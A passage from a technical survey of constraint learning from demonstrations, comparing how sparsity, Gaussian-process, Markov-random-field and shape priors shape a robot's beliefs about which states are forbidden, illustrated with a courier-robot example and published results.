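In the courier example, the reward is minus the number of minutes walked, so costs are also in minutes. A cost of c for entering a room multiplies the weight of routes through it by e^(−c), whereas a constraint would reduce that weight to zero. Suppose b is 1 minute and 20 couriers avoid a room that each would visit with probability 0.3 if there were no cost. The MAP estimate under the Laplace prior is then a cost of 2.1 minutes, and the robot would cross the room whenever that saved more than 2.1 minutes. On the same evidence,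 a learner with a Bernoulli prior of 0.05 would be 98.5% sure that the room was off limits. The estimated cost grows slowly with more data, and ten times as many couriers avoiding the room would add only 2.3 minutes to it.

For a room without evidence, the two priors can have the same average cost. In the table, the Laplace prior has an average cost of 1 minute. The spike-and-slab prior also averages 1 minute, because it gives a 95% chance of zero cost and a 5% chance of a cost drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 minutes.

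| Cost of entering a room without evidence | Laplace prior | Spike-and-slab prior |
|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Chance that it is exactly zero | 0% | 95% |
| Chance that it exceeds 10 minutes | 0.005% | 3% |

The Laplace prior assumes that every state has some cost but almost none has a large one. This describes constraints poorly, because they are rare and severe, but it makes computation easier. In the maximum-entropy model with known outcomes, every local optimum of the MAP problem with an L1 penalty is also global, so an ordinary optimiser can solve it. A spike-and-slab prior requires a search over combinations of zero and non-zero costs, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional state.

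### The greedy algorithm's hidden prior

Scobee and Sastry considered penalizing the number of constraints, which would have been equivalent to a sparsity prior. They expected searching all combinations to be intractable, so they chose a greedy algorithm instead. Each candidate constraint forbids one state, one action or one feature. The algorithm calculates the share of trajectories that would include each forbidden item under the constraints found so far. It discards candidates whose forbidden item appears in a demonstration, adds the remaining one with the largest share, and recalculates the shares.

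The algorithm stops when the next constraint would barely reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the distributions of predicted and observed trajectories differ. Adding a state with visit probability p to the constraints reduces the divergence by −log(1 − p). With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used, the algorithm accepts a state only if p is above 0.095.

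That cut-off has the same form as the one under the sparsity prior, but it does not depend on N. Scobee and Sastry chose the KL divergence for this reason, because the probability of a whole data set shrinks as the data set grows. In Bayesian terms, though, the number of demonstrations is part of the evidence. A fixed threshold d gives the same cut-off as a sparsity prior with

ρ = 1/(1 + e^(Nd))

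so the implied prior changes with the size of the data set.

| Demonstrations N | Visit probability needed, ρ = 0.05 | Visit probability needed, threshold 0.1 | ρ implied by the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.445 | 0.095 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.137 | 0.095 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.095 | 4 × 10^(−44) |

With 5 demonstrations, the algorithm behaves as if more than a third of all states were forbidden, but with 1,000 it behaves as if almost none were. The threshold matches a prior of 0.05 only at about 29 demonstrations.

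The mismatch causes errors in both directions. After a single demonstration, the algorithm will forbid an unvisited state with a visit probability of 0.1, although that evidence would raise a 5% prior that the state is forbidden to only 5.5%. After 100 demonstrations, it will not forbid an unvisited state with a visit probability of 0.09, although a learner with the same prior would be 99.8% certain that the state is forbidden.

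Scobee and Sastry's main simulation used a 9 × 9 grid, 100 demonstrations and the threshold of 0.1. The algorithm correctly chose a feature constraint, then an action constraint and then a state constraint, but it never found the true constraint on moving diagonally up and to the left. A learner with a sparsity prior of 0.05 would also have missed this constraint unless the move appeared in at least 2.9% of unconstrained trajectories. With enough demonstrations, though, a learner with a sparsity prior would find any constraint with a visit probability above zero, while the greedy algorithm will never find one with a visit probability below 9.5%.

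In the experiments, false constraints were more common with lower thresholds and with fewer demonstrations. The formula explains the effect of the number of demonstrations, because the algorithm can wrongly forbid an allowed state only if every demonstrator happens to miss it. If the state's visit probability is right at the cut-off for a threshold of 0.1, this happens 90% of the time with one demonstration, 37% with 10 and 0.005% with 100.

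The same calculation may account for the three false constraints in the study with 16 volunteers. If each volunteer walked across the room once, there would be about a 20% chance that all 16 missed a given free cell at the cut-off, and only a few such cells would be needed to produce three errors. A higher threshold would have removed some of these errors. But the algorithm also left parts of the real obstacle unmarked, and Scobee and Sastry note that finding those parts would have required a lower threshold.

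The test by McPherson and colleagues in the 2021 extension to uncertain outcomes shows how hard it is to decide when to stop adding constraints. The first three constraints raised the likelihood of the demonstrations dramatically, and the gains became small after the fourth. The fifth constraint was still correct, but the sixth was the false one described earlier. The size of the gains alone gave no clear sign to stop after the fifth.

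Scobee and Sastry prove a guarantee for the greedy search. After i rounds, the chosen constraints rule out trajectories whose total probability is at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i times the most that any i constraints could rule out. This factor is 75% after two rounds and never falls below 63%. However, the guarantee concerns how well the constraints explain the demonstrations, and a false constraint can explain them as well as a true one. Zhang and colleagues noted in October 2026 that inverse constrained reinforcement learning still has few guarantees about how accurately its methods recover constraints.

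These early experiments were small, but the greedy algorithm is still in use. Shah and colleagues (2026) kept both the search and the threshold, and they call choosing the threshold arguably the most critical step of their method. They cite a usual range of 0.01 to 2. At 0.01, the algorithm forbids an unvisited state if at least about 1% of trajectories would have entered it, and at 2, only if at least 86% would have. With the 20 trajectories in their main example, a threshold of 0.05 implies a ρ of 0.27.

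At that threshold, their method found 95.5% of the forbidden states over 50 simulated runs, and 87% of the states it marked were truly forbidden. The other 13% were allowed. The false positive rate mentioned earlier is much lower, at 2.1%, because it is a share of all the allowed states, most of which no reasonable method would mark. Scobee and Sastry use "false positive rate" for the share of chosen constraints that are false, so the two papers' rates aren't comparable.

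### What a sparse prior gets wrong

Liu and colleagues describe the goal of inverse constrained reinforcement learning as finding the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrators' behaviour. Favouring small constraints means presuming that unknown states are allowed. This is usually right, because most states in most environments are allowed, and it keeps plans feasible. If 5 of the 100 eastern rooms are forbidden, a sparse MAP estimate classifies 95 of them correctly and lets the robot make its delivery. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which forbids any room that couriers might have entered but didn't, could classify only 5 correctly and leave the robot at the entrance to the wing.

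But the sparse estimate's five errors are all false safe, meaning the robot treats a forbidden room as allowed. This is the only kind of error the estimate can make about states without evidence, because it allows all of them. Such errors may be acceptable if the forbidden rooms are merely private, but if one contains exposed high-voltage equipment, counting correct labels is the wrong way to judge the prior.

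Dangerous states may also be more common in places nobody recorded. Couriers have little reason to visit plant rooms, electrical cupboards or chemical stores, and people who record demonstrations tend to avoid hazardous places. Suppose 2% of the rooms near the couriers' routes are forbidden, compared with 20% of the rooms they never need to enter. A modeller who set ρ to match the rooms near the routes would expect 2 forbidden rooms among 100 unrecorded ones, when there are probably about 20, and could not detect the mistake from the demonstrations.

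*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes a method with the opposite default. It trains an agent using Q-values, which estimate the total future reward of taking an action in a given state. Training maximises the Q-values of demonstrated actions and keeps those of actions in undemonstrated states lower on average. The agent therefore tends to stay where demonstrators went, and if it reaches a state that is probably unsafe, it should look for actions that restore safety.

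This is milder than forbidding every unvisited state, because it makes those states less attractive without ruling them out. But it still penalises harmless states along with dangerous ones, so a delivery robot trained this way might take a long detour around a wing of ordinary offices. Whether this is better than a sparse prior depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

Independent priors have another problem, whether ρ is low or high. Their predictions depend on how finely the modeller divides up the map, even when the building and the robot's information about it stay the same. Suppose a 10-metre corridor runs through the unrecorded wing and ρ is 0.05. If the map uses one-metre cells, the corridor crosses 10 of them and has a 60% chance of being open. With half-metre cells it crosses 20, and the chance falls to 36%. With 10-centimetre cells it crosses 100, and the chance is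 only 0.6%.

The modeller could restore the 60% on the finest map by lowering ρ to 0.005, but the robot would then expect only 0.5% of the floor to be forbidden, instead of 5%. No single value of ρ can preserve both numbers when cells are independent, because the prior scatters forbidden cells across the floor one by one. Real obstacles and locked rooms cover many neighbouring cells, so a prior that gave the same answers at every resolution would have to make neighbouring cells likely to share the same status.

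## Gaussian-process priors: nearby states are treated alike

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which values at nearby inputs are correlated. Used as a prior over constraints, it makes neighbouring states likely to have the same status, so when couriers walk over one spot, the robot becomes more confident about the floor beside it. This effect fades with distance until the robot relies on the prior alone. The GP's predictions don't depend on how finely a modeller divides the map.

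### From a smooth function to a probability

The construction starts with a latent (unobserved) function g that assigns a number to every position x. If g(x) ≤ 0, the position is allowed, and if g(x) > 0, it is forbidden. The boundary of the forbidden region runs where g(x) = 0. The learner doesn't know g, so it treats g as a draw from a GP, which has a mean function and a kernel. The mean function m(x) is the value the learner expects at x before it sees any data. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the values at two positions. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

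k(x, x′) = s² × e^(−d²/(2ℓ²))

where d is the distance between the two positions, s² is the prior variance and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how far the correlation reaches. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three.

Suppose the learner observes values y at positions X, with noise of variance σ². The posterior at a new position x is a normal distribution with

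mean(x) = m(x) + k(x, X) [K + σ²I]^(−1) (y − m(X))

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σ²I]^(−1) k(X, x)

Here K holds the covariances among the observed positions, and I is the identity matrix. The posterior mean equals the prior mean plus a correction for how far the observations departed from it, and the correction is larger where the correlation is stronger. The variance starts at s² and shrinks near observations, whatever their values were. The probability that x is allowed is the probability that g(x) is at most zero:

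P(x is allowed) = Φ(−mean(x) / standard deviation(x))

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Far from all data, k(x, X) approaches zero, and so do both corrections. The probability then approaches Φ(−m(x)/s), which depends only on the prior.

The lecture notes *Statistical Machine Learning Gaussian Processes* illustrate the formulas with a prior that has mean zero, variance one and length scale one. The table below adds a single exact observation, g = −1. Its middle column shows the chance that a state is allowed at various distances from that observation, and the other columns change only the prior mean.

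| Distance from the observation | Prior mean −1 | Prior mean 0 | Prior mean +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

Half a length scale from the observation, the three learners nearly agree. At three length scales, they are back to their prior beliefs, so one is fairly sure that the state is allowed and another is fairly sure that it is forbidden, even though both saw the same observation. *The Kernel Cookbook*, a guide to choosing kernels, says that the kernel "determines almost all the generalization properties of a GP model". This is true near the data, but farther away the ratio of the prior mean to the prior standard deviation determines how strongly a learner believes that a state is allowed or forbidden.

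A modeller can choose this ratio to match any of the independent priors. A mean of −1.645 standard deviations gives every state a 5% chance of being forbidden, as a sparsity prior with ρ = 0.05 does, but the forbidden states now come in patches. With a length scale of 2 metres, the forbidden stretches along a straight line across the floor average 2.4 metres. The 10-metre corridor's chance of being open, which fell from 60% to 0.6% under the independent prior as the cells shrank, is now at least 74% on any grid, however fine. With a length scale of half a metre, that figure drops to roughly 40%. The length scale therefore has the influence that cell size had before, but it expresses a belief about the building rather than an arbitrary choice about the map.

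The patches don't help with the east storeroom. If it lies 40 metres from the nearest recorded position and the length scale is 2 metres, the correlation is e^(−200), and the robot's belief about the storeroom stays at 5%. A GP over positions also can't apply evidence about the west storeroom to the east one, because it measures similarity only by distance.

### Finding the boundary in the demonstrations

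A real visit reveals only that g is at most zero, not that it equals −1, as the example assumed. Under the zero-mean prior, a learner that knows only the sign of g at one position gives states at the same four distances probabilities of 0.84, 0.71, 0.54 and 0.50 of being allowed. Demonstrations give exact values of g only where a path touches the boundary, because g is zero there.

*Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) bases its method on these contact points. The method assumes that each demonstration is locally optimal, so no small change would lower its cost without breaking a constraint. Such a path satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which require the cost gradient and the constraint gradients, with each constraint gradient scaled by a non-negative multiplier, to sum to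 zero at every point on the path. A constraint's multiplier is zero unless the path touches that constraint's boundary.

Suppose a courier's cost is the sum of the squared distances between successive positions, and three successive positions are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The gradient of the cost at the middle position is (0, 4), so the courier could have lowered the cost by moving that position downwards. If no known constraint prevented this, an unknown one must have. It has to contribute (0, −4) to cancel the cost gradient, so g increases downwards and the forbidden region lies directly below. If the middle position had been (1, 0), the cost gradient would have been zero, and the path would have looked the same whether the courier was walking along a wall or across open floor.

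The method automates this reasoning. For each time step, it sets the multiplier of the unknown constraint to zero and solves a linear program to see whether the known constraints, such as the vehicle's dynamics, can balance the equation alone. If they can't, the path must be touching the unknown boundary. Chou and his co-authors prove that this check never wrongly flags a point when the demonstrations are locally optimal, but it can miss points where the boundary is flat. In a test with a simulated car, the check correctly did not flag a path that curved only because the car couldn't turn more sharply.

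Another linear program finds a gradient of g at each contact point. The data determine only its direction, because a steeper gradient with a smaller multiplier would fit equally well. Sometimes the direction is uncertain too, such as when a car begins to brake or turn just before it reaches an obstacle. The method therefore searches for alternative gradients that point sideways or backwards, and discards any contact point where it finds one.

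The method fits the GP to a value of zero and a gradient at each of the remaining points. The derivative of a GP is also a GP, so the posterior formulas can include both values and gradients. To choose the length scale and variance, the method maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the functions that the prior could generate. It adds a penalty if the fitted GP leaves too much doubt about whether the visited states are allowed. Most visited states affect the fit only through this penalty, because their exact values of g are unknown.

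Chou and colleagues do not name their mean function, but their formula for the posterior mean has no term for it, which implies a prior mean of zero. Their code may have differed from the formula, because they used the GPyTorch library, whose example for data with derivatives uses a constant mean that training can adjust. A fitted constant could give distant states a default other than 50%, and its value would come from the boundary points and the other visited states.

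A courier who steps aside to greet a colleague might produce the same three positions, and the method would wrongly infer a boundary. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that real demonstrations are often not exactly optimal. In their tests, an optimiser generated the demonstrations, so this problem hardly arose.

### The same posterior with different margins

Those tests covered five tasks. A point robot wiped the inside and outside of a cup, a car had to stay below a certain elevation on hilly ground, a simulated quadrotor flew around two boxes and then around a tree, and a three-link robot arm had to avoid an obstacle. The number of demonstrations ranged from 4 for the cup to 50 for the arm.

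To measure accuracy, Chou and colleagues classified a state as allowed if its posterior mean plus τ standard deviations was at most zero, that is, if it had a probability of at least Φ(τ) of being allowed. Φ(τ) is 50% for τ = 0, 84% for τ = 1, 97.7% for τ = 2 and 99% for τ = 2.33. The table gives the percentage of states that were false safe (forbidden but classified as allowed) and false unsafe (allowed but classified as forbidden).

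| Task and error | τ = 0 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | τ = 2.33 | Boxes | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, false safe | <0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 22.62 | 52.71 |
| Cup, false unsafe | 0.02 | 1.29 | 3.53 | 4.68 | 5.28 | 0.00 |
| Car, false safe | 1.74 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 5.95 | 15.56 |
| Car, false unsafe | 0.42 | 58.76 | 64.81 | 66.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Two boxes, false safe | 3.23 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 10.86 |
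| Two boxes, false unsafe | 1.65 | 81.15 | 86.64 | 87.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tree, false safe | 0.59 | 0.06 | <0.01 | 0.00 | 14.87 | 23.43 |
| Tree, false unsafe | 0.73 | 11.11 | 31.41 | 37.77 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Arm, false safe | 1.40 | 0.16 | 0.01 | <0.01 | 17.18 | 15.03 |
| Arm, false unsafe | 0.66 | 57.29 | 70.64 | 73.49 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

For the car, raising the margin from 0 to 2.33 standard deviations cut the false safe rate from 1.74% to 0.04%, but it raised the false unsafe rate from 0.4% to 66%. Most of that increase came with the first standard deviation. A prior mean of zero would explain this. With that mean, a state far from the data has about a 50% chance of being allowed, which is below the 84% that a margin of one standard deviation requires.

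The low error rate with no margin is more surprising, since the GP posterior is almost uninformative about the distant states it classifies correctly. Suppose the prior variance and length scale are one, and the GP is conditioned on a single boundary point with g = 0 and a slope of 1 towards the obstacle. Three length scales outside the boundary, the posterior mean is −0.03 and the standard deviation is 1.00. The state has a 51% chance of being allowed, so it passes the test with no margin. Almost all such states were allowed in these tests, so labels with barely more than 50% probability were almost always correct.

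The same posterior can therefore make unvisited states allowed or forbidden by default, depending on the margin. Far from the data, a state counts as allowed if m + τs ≤ 0, so adding a margin of τ standard deviations has the same effect as raising the prior mean m by τs. With a prior mean of −1.645 standard deviations, distant states would count as allowed at τ = 1 but forbidden at τ = 2.

The cup was an exception, with only 4.7% of states wrongly labelled unsafe at the largest margin. The demonstrations traced both of its surfaces, so little of the test area was far from a boundary point. For the two boxes, the largest margin left almost nothing classified as allowed. If the figures are shares of all states, at least 10.9% of states were forbidden, since the neural network misclassified that many as safe. At most 89.1% were therefore allowed, and the GP wrongly labelled 87.2% of all states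 unsafe, which leaves at most 1.9% correctly classified as allowed.

*Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, a workshop version by Wang, Chou and Berenson, gives some idea of how much extra demonstrations help. With 13 demonstrations around the tree, the largest margin produced a false unsafe rate of 67.6%, compared with 37.8% for 25 demonstrations in the later paper, though the training settings also changed. The workshop method classified a state as allowed if g was at most a fitted offset θ. Far from the data, this has the same effect as lowering the prior mean by θ.

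Chou and colleagues consider this caution desirable in some cases, because it keeps a robot near recorded paths and away from hazards that no demonstration revealed. They also list it as a limitation, because a robot might avoid large areas for no reason. Their planner calculates the probability that a whole path is safe, rather than using the margins in the table. In the tests, that probability had to be at least 90%. The calculation is correct only if the true constraint resembles a draw from the fitted GP, so it depends on the prior wherever the path passes through states the data doesn't cover.

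The other two columns show how much the form of the hypothesis matters. The box method approximated the forbidden region as a union of axis-aligned boxes. It made no errors in the two-box task, where it was given the correct number of boxes in advance. With six boxes for the tree, it ran out of time after two hours and missed the upper part. The neural network trained on the same contact points as the GP, but there were only about a hundred, and it failed to fit the gradients. It classified almost every state as allowed, so its false unsafe rate was close to zero. This comparison is weak evidence about networks trained on more data or with a different method.

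The newer *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* keeps much of this design, and its formula for the posterior mean again has no prior-mean term. The method requests demonstrations near boundary points where the variance is high. After a few rounds in a quadcopter test, it correctly classified 99.2% of 27,000 sampled positions, compared with 94.2% when start and goal positions were random. When the method picks some of its start and goal positions, it requires only a 55% chance that they are allowed, barely above the 50% that a zero-mean GP gives to every state far from the data. The printed formula for this check omits the minus sign inside Φ, so it gives the probability that a state is forbidden, since g ≤ 0 means allowed.

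GPs also need much more computation as the data grow. Zhang and colleagues list this as a drawback of GP constraint learning, along with its need for known dynamics. The standard calculation inverts a matrix with one row for every observed number. A hundred boundary points in three dimensions provide 400 numbers, counting values and gradients. Ten thousand points provide 40,000, and the inversion takes about a million times as much work.

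### Where smoothness misleads

In the task with two boxes, the learned obstacles were hollow. The arm's errors also lay mostly inside its obstacle, and the car's GP misclassified the middles of two forbidden hills. No demonstration can enter these places, so the GP has to extrapolate from the boundary, and its predictions become less certain farther inside the obstacle, just as they do farther outside. For the earlier example of a single boundary point with a slope of 1, the table shows the chance that states on the obstacle's side are forbidden.

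| Length scales past the boundary | Chance forbidden, prior mean 0 | Chance forbidden, prior mean −1.645 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.06 |

Under a zero mean, the probability that the deep interior of an obstacle is allowed is close to 50%, so a small ripple in the fitted function is enough to make it look allowed. A negative mean makes the problem worse. The setting that sensibly treats most of the unrecorded floor as open also makes the robot 94% sure it could stand three length scales inside a solid obstacle.

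This error may not matter for a robot that moves continuously, since it would have to cross the correctly marked boundary to reach the hollow part. It matters more if the robot can start inside the region, or if the planner checks only widely spaced points along a path and misses the boundary. A margin also rules out the hollow part, because the GP is uncertain there, but it rules out the distant open floor too.

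The boxes also had ripples around them, which Chou and colleagues call ringing. At the corner of a box, the surface turns abruptly by 90 degrees. A squared-exponential kernel favours smooth functions, and a smooth function that has to match the gradients on both sides of a corner tends to overshoot. Where the overshoot crosses zero, it creates a patch of forbidden floor outside the box or allowed floor inside it.

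A less visible problem is that a GP with a squared exponential kernel applies one length scale to the whole building, although all the evidence for that length scale comes from the places that demonstrators visited. This kernel is stationary, which Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, define as depending only on the difference between two positions. The fitted length scale might be 1 metre if the couriers walked around narrow pillars, but 6 metres if they walked around a large atrium.

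Under the zero-mean prior, a position 3 metres from an observation of g = −1 has a 50% chance of being allowed if the length scale is 1 metre, 78% if it is 3 metres and 97% if it is 6 metres. Data from the atrium would therefore make the robot confident that floor nobody had crossed was allowed, even in a wing full of small hazards, and nothing recorded near the atrium could reveal the mistake.

A learner that assumes smoothness also can't predict an isolated hazard. Suppose an open hatch lies between two straight courier routes that run 1 metre apart, and the length scale is 1 metre. The routes don't bend, so they provide no contact points. If the learner treats g as −1 at the nearest position on each route, the squared-exponential kernel gives the spot midway between them a probability of about 1.5 × 10^(−10) of being forbidden. Very smooth functions almost never rise from −1 to above zero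 and back within 1 metre.

*Gaussian Processes*, a TU Delft course book, notes that the squared-exponential kernel is infinitely differentiable, which is not always desirable, and presents the Matérn kernel as an alternative. Its extra parameter, ν, controls roughness. With ν = 3/2, the functions have a slope everywhere but can bend sharply. With ν = 1/2, the kernel becomes the exponential kernel, e^(−d/ℓ), and the functions are jagged. The table compares the kernels under a zero-mean prior with unit variance and length scale when every observation is −1.

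| Quantity | Squared exponential | Matérn, ν = 3/2 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance allowed, 0.5 from one observation | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Chance allowed, 1 from one observation | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Chance allowed, 3 from one observation | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Chance forbidden, midway between two observations 1 apart | 1.5 × 10^(−10) | 0.005 | 0.10 |

The rougher kernels give the hatch a much higher probability. A 10% chance may be too pessimistic for ordinary floor, but it would let the robot revise its belief if a sensor reported a hole. The choice of kernel doesn't affect the default far from the data, because all of the kernels return to the prior mean there. Chou and colleagues' method needs gradients, which the exponential kernel can't provide because its functions aren't differentiable. A Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 can provide them, and should cope better with the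 corners of a box.

### Linking cells on a grid

A modeller can also link neighbouring cells directly, without a latent function. In a Markov random field, the status of each cell depends on the rest of the map only through its neighbours. The simplest version for yes-or-no labels is the Ising model. Each pair of adjacent cells with different labels multiplies the probability of the map by e^(−J), where J is the strength of the link. With J = 0, all maps are equally probable, as under the uniform prior over sets.

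Before any evidence, the log-odds that a cell is forbidden, given its four neighbours, are J × (forbidden neighbours − allowed neighbours). If all four neighbours are forbidden, J = 0.5 gives log-odds of 2, or a probability of 88%. An independent uniform prior would leave that cell at 50%, so the increase comes entirely from the assumed link between neighbours.

Unlike the GP's correlation, this influence doesn't always fade with distance. With J = 0.5, it nearly disappears after a few cells. But on a large square grid, the model changes abruptly once J exceeds about 0.88, and almost all the probability goes to maps that are mostly allowed or mostly forbidden. With J = 1, learning that a single cell is allowed raises the probability for any other cell from 50% to about 92% or more, however far away it is. A modeller who wanted only to make neighbours similar would also have made the robot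 draw conclusions about distant cells from a single observation.

Adding a sparsity penalty for each forbidden cell prevents this, but the two assumptions then conflict. With ρ = 0.05 and J = 1, each forbidden cell adds a penalty of 2.94 and each mismatched pair adds 1. Filling a one-cell hole in an obstacle removes four mismatched pairs, which outweighs the penalty for one more forbidden cell, so the MAP estimate fills it. Filling a two-by-two hole removes eight mismatched pairs but adds 11.8 in sparsity penalties, so the estimate leaves it open. Stronger links would fill larger holes, but they would also make small hazards less probable under the prior. Even with J = 1, a cell whose four neighbours are all allowed has only a 0.1% chance of being forbidden, instead of 5%.

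Unlike a smooth GP, a Markov random field can represent square corners without ringing, and it works directly with the yes-or-no labels that many constraint learners use. However, its links join neighbouring cells whatever their size, so a modeller who halves the cell size has to choose J again to keep obstacles the same width in metres. It also lacks the GP's simple formula for the posterior, so on a large map a learner usually has to sample many complete sets of labels to estimate the probability that one cell is forbidden.

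## Priors over the shape of the forbidden region

Gaussian processes and Markov random fields make neighbouring states likely to share a status, but they barely restrict the outline of the forbidden region. A modeller often knows more about that outline. Shelves are roughly boxes, a speed limit is a single threshold, and a fence divides a yard along a straight line. A shape prior gives probability only to regions of a chosen form.

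On the 5 × 5 grid of Chou and colleagues, a prior that allows only solid rectangles leaves just 225 of the roughly 33.5 million possible forbidden regions. A learner with this prior needs much less evidence to settle on a region. But the true region in that example was U-shaped, so any rectangle the learner chose would have been wrong.

### What follows from each shape

Suppose a robot learns that the spots (2, 1) and (5, 3) on an open floor are forbidden and that (1, 4) is allowed, where coordinates are in metres east and north of a corner. The table shows what else is then certain under four assumptions about the forbidden region. A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a half-plane is everything on one side of a straight line.

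| Assumed forbidden region | Also certainly forbidden | Also certainly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Any set of points | Nothing | Nothing |
| One convex region | The line between the two forbidden spots | Any spot from which a straight path through (1, 4) leads on to that line |
| One box aligned with the walls | The 3 × 2 metre rectangle between the two forbidden spots | Everything at least as far west and as far north as (1, 4) |
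| One half-plane | The line between the spots, and everything behind it as seen from (1, 4) | The same as for a convex region |

Assuming a shape for the constraint reduces the evidence needed by more as the number of dimensions grows. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* describes a robot arm whose hand had to stay inside a six-dimensional box, with three limits on position and three on orientation. Seven simulated demonstrations were enough to recover the box almost exactly. With ten cells per dimension, a grid over the same space would have a million cells, and a prior that treats the cells as independent would need evidence about each one. For a quadrotor with a box-shaped limit on its rotation rates, two demonstrations were enough.

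### The truncated prior

In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson turn a family of shapes into a belief. A list of numbers, θ, describes each region in the family. For a box on a floor plan, θ contains the positions of the four sides. The modeller chooses a prior p(θ), and the learner then checks whether the demonstrations are locally optimal under each value of θ, using the same KKT conditions as the Gaussian-process method. The belief is

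b(θ) = p(θ) / (total prior probability of all consistent values) if θ is consistent with the demonstrations

b(θ) = 0 otherwise

Every consistent value thus keeps its prior weight, every other value gets zero, and the division makes the total one again.

For example, couriers who walk along a corridor from the west always turn back at the 4-metre mark, so the robot knows that a forbidden stretch starts there. It assumes that the stretch is a single interval whose end is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 10 metres. A courier then steps out of a side door at 8 metres, which shows that this position is allowed. This rules out every end beyond 8 metres and leaves the ends from 4 to 8 metres equally likely. The position at 5 metres is forbidden if the interval extends past it, so the probability that it is forbidden is 0.75. At 6 metres the probability is 0.5.

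| Position | Chance forbidden, before the courier at 8 | After, all lengths equally likely | After, longer intervals favoured | After, independent prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

The robot is certain that position 9 is allowed, even though nobody has visited it. The prior allows only one forbidden interval, and an interval that starts at 4 can't include 9 without also including 8, which is known to be allowed. Under an independent prior with the same starting probabilities, the probability that 9 is forbidden would remain 0.17.

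The column that favours longer intervals uses an alternative prior from the same paper, which weights each box by its size and makes a planner more cautious. This change affects only the probabilities between 4 and 8. The zero at 8 comes from the courier's visit, and the zero at 9 comes from that visit together with the choice of family.

Repetition has no effect under the all-or-nothing likelihood. Twenty more couriers at the side door would leave position 6 at 0.5, because they rule out no further ends. This keeps the learner from mistaking habit for evidence, but it also discards real evidence. Local optimality compares a path only with slight variations of itself, so if a wall separates the corridor from the atrium in the first example, the corridor route is locally optimal whether or not the atrium is forbidden. The three detours that raised the robot's belief from 20% to 90% under the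 maximum-entropy model would then leave it at 20%.

### Guaranteed states

A state is guaranteed safe or guaranteed unsafe when all the consistent values of θ agree on it. In the corridor, the positions before 4 and from 8 onwards are guaranteed safe, and those in between are undecided. If the robot bumped into something at position 6, everything from 4 to 6 would become guaranteed unsafe, and the probability that position 7 is unsafe would rise to 0.5.

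*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) explains why such labels can be trusted. If the family contains the true region and the demonstrations are locally optimal under the true constraint, the true value of θ is always among the consistent ones. So when all the consistent values give a state the same label, that label is correct.

A learner can test a single state without listing all the consistent values. The 2019 method uses a solver to search for a consistent region that leaves the state allowed. If none exists, the state is guaranteed unsafe. The method then searches for a consistent region that forbids the state, and if none exists, the state is guaranteed safe. If both kinds of region exist, the demonstrations do not determine whether the state is safe.

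Computing probabilities requires the whole consistent set, which is harder to find. Chou, Ozay and Berenson prove that if the forbidden region is a union of boxes, the consistent values of θ also form a union of boxes, in the space of possible side positions. Their algorithm searches for the largest box of values that all satisfy the KKT conditions, removes it from the search and repeats until no consistent values are left. They prove that this finds every consistent value in a finite number of rounds. In the corridor, one round would return all the ends from 4 to 8.

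If an obstacle's sides can tilt, the consistent set can have slanted or curved edges, and filling it exactly might take infinitely many boxes. In that case, the algorithm uses zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes built by adding line segments together. They fit slanted edges better than boxes do and are easier to handle than general polytopes.

In one test, the learner received a single demonstration of a quadrotor carrying a payload of unknown weight around an obstacle. Six numbers described the obstacle, and a seventh set the limit on the motors' squared control effort. The demonstration showed that any value up to 97.85 was safe, because a limit that allows one value also allows every lower one. It did not settle whether values from 97.85 to 100 were safe, or how far the obstacle extended in one horizontal direction.

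Some newer methods use shape families but return only one consistent or best-fitting value. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a method for controlling robots from language instructions, searches for one set of parameters that fits both the safe demonstrations and simulated trajectories that score better on the task objective. When the form of the constraint is known, Zhang and colleagues fit its parameters using dynamics learned from the demonstrations, and they use a neural network only when the form is unknown. In the corridor, a single value has the same drawback as a MAP estimate, because it might put the end of the interval at 4.5 or at 7.5 without showing that the other was equally likely.

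### When the shape is wrong

The 2019 paper also proves that the guaranteed labels are all correct if the learner allows at least as many boxes as the true region needs, but that a learner allowing too few can label safe states forbidden and forbidden states safe.

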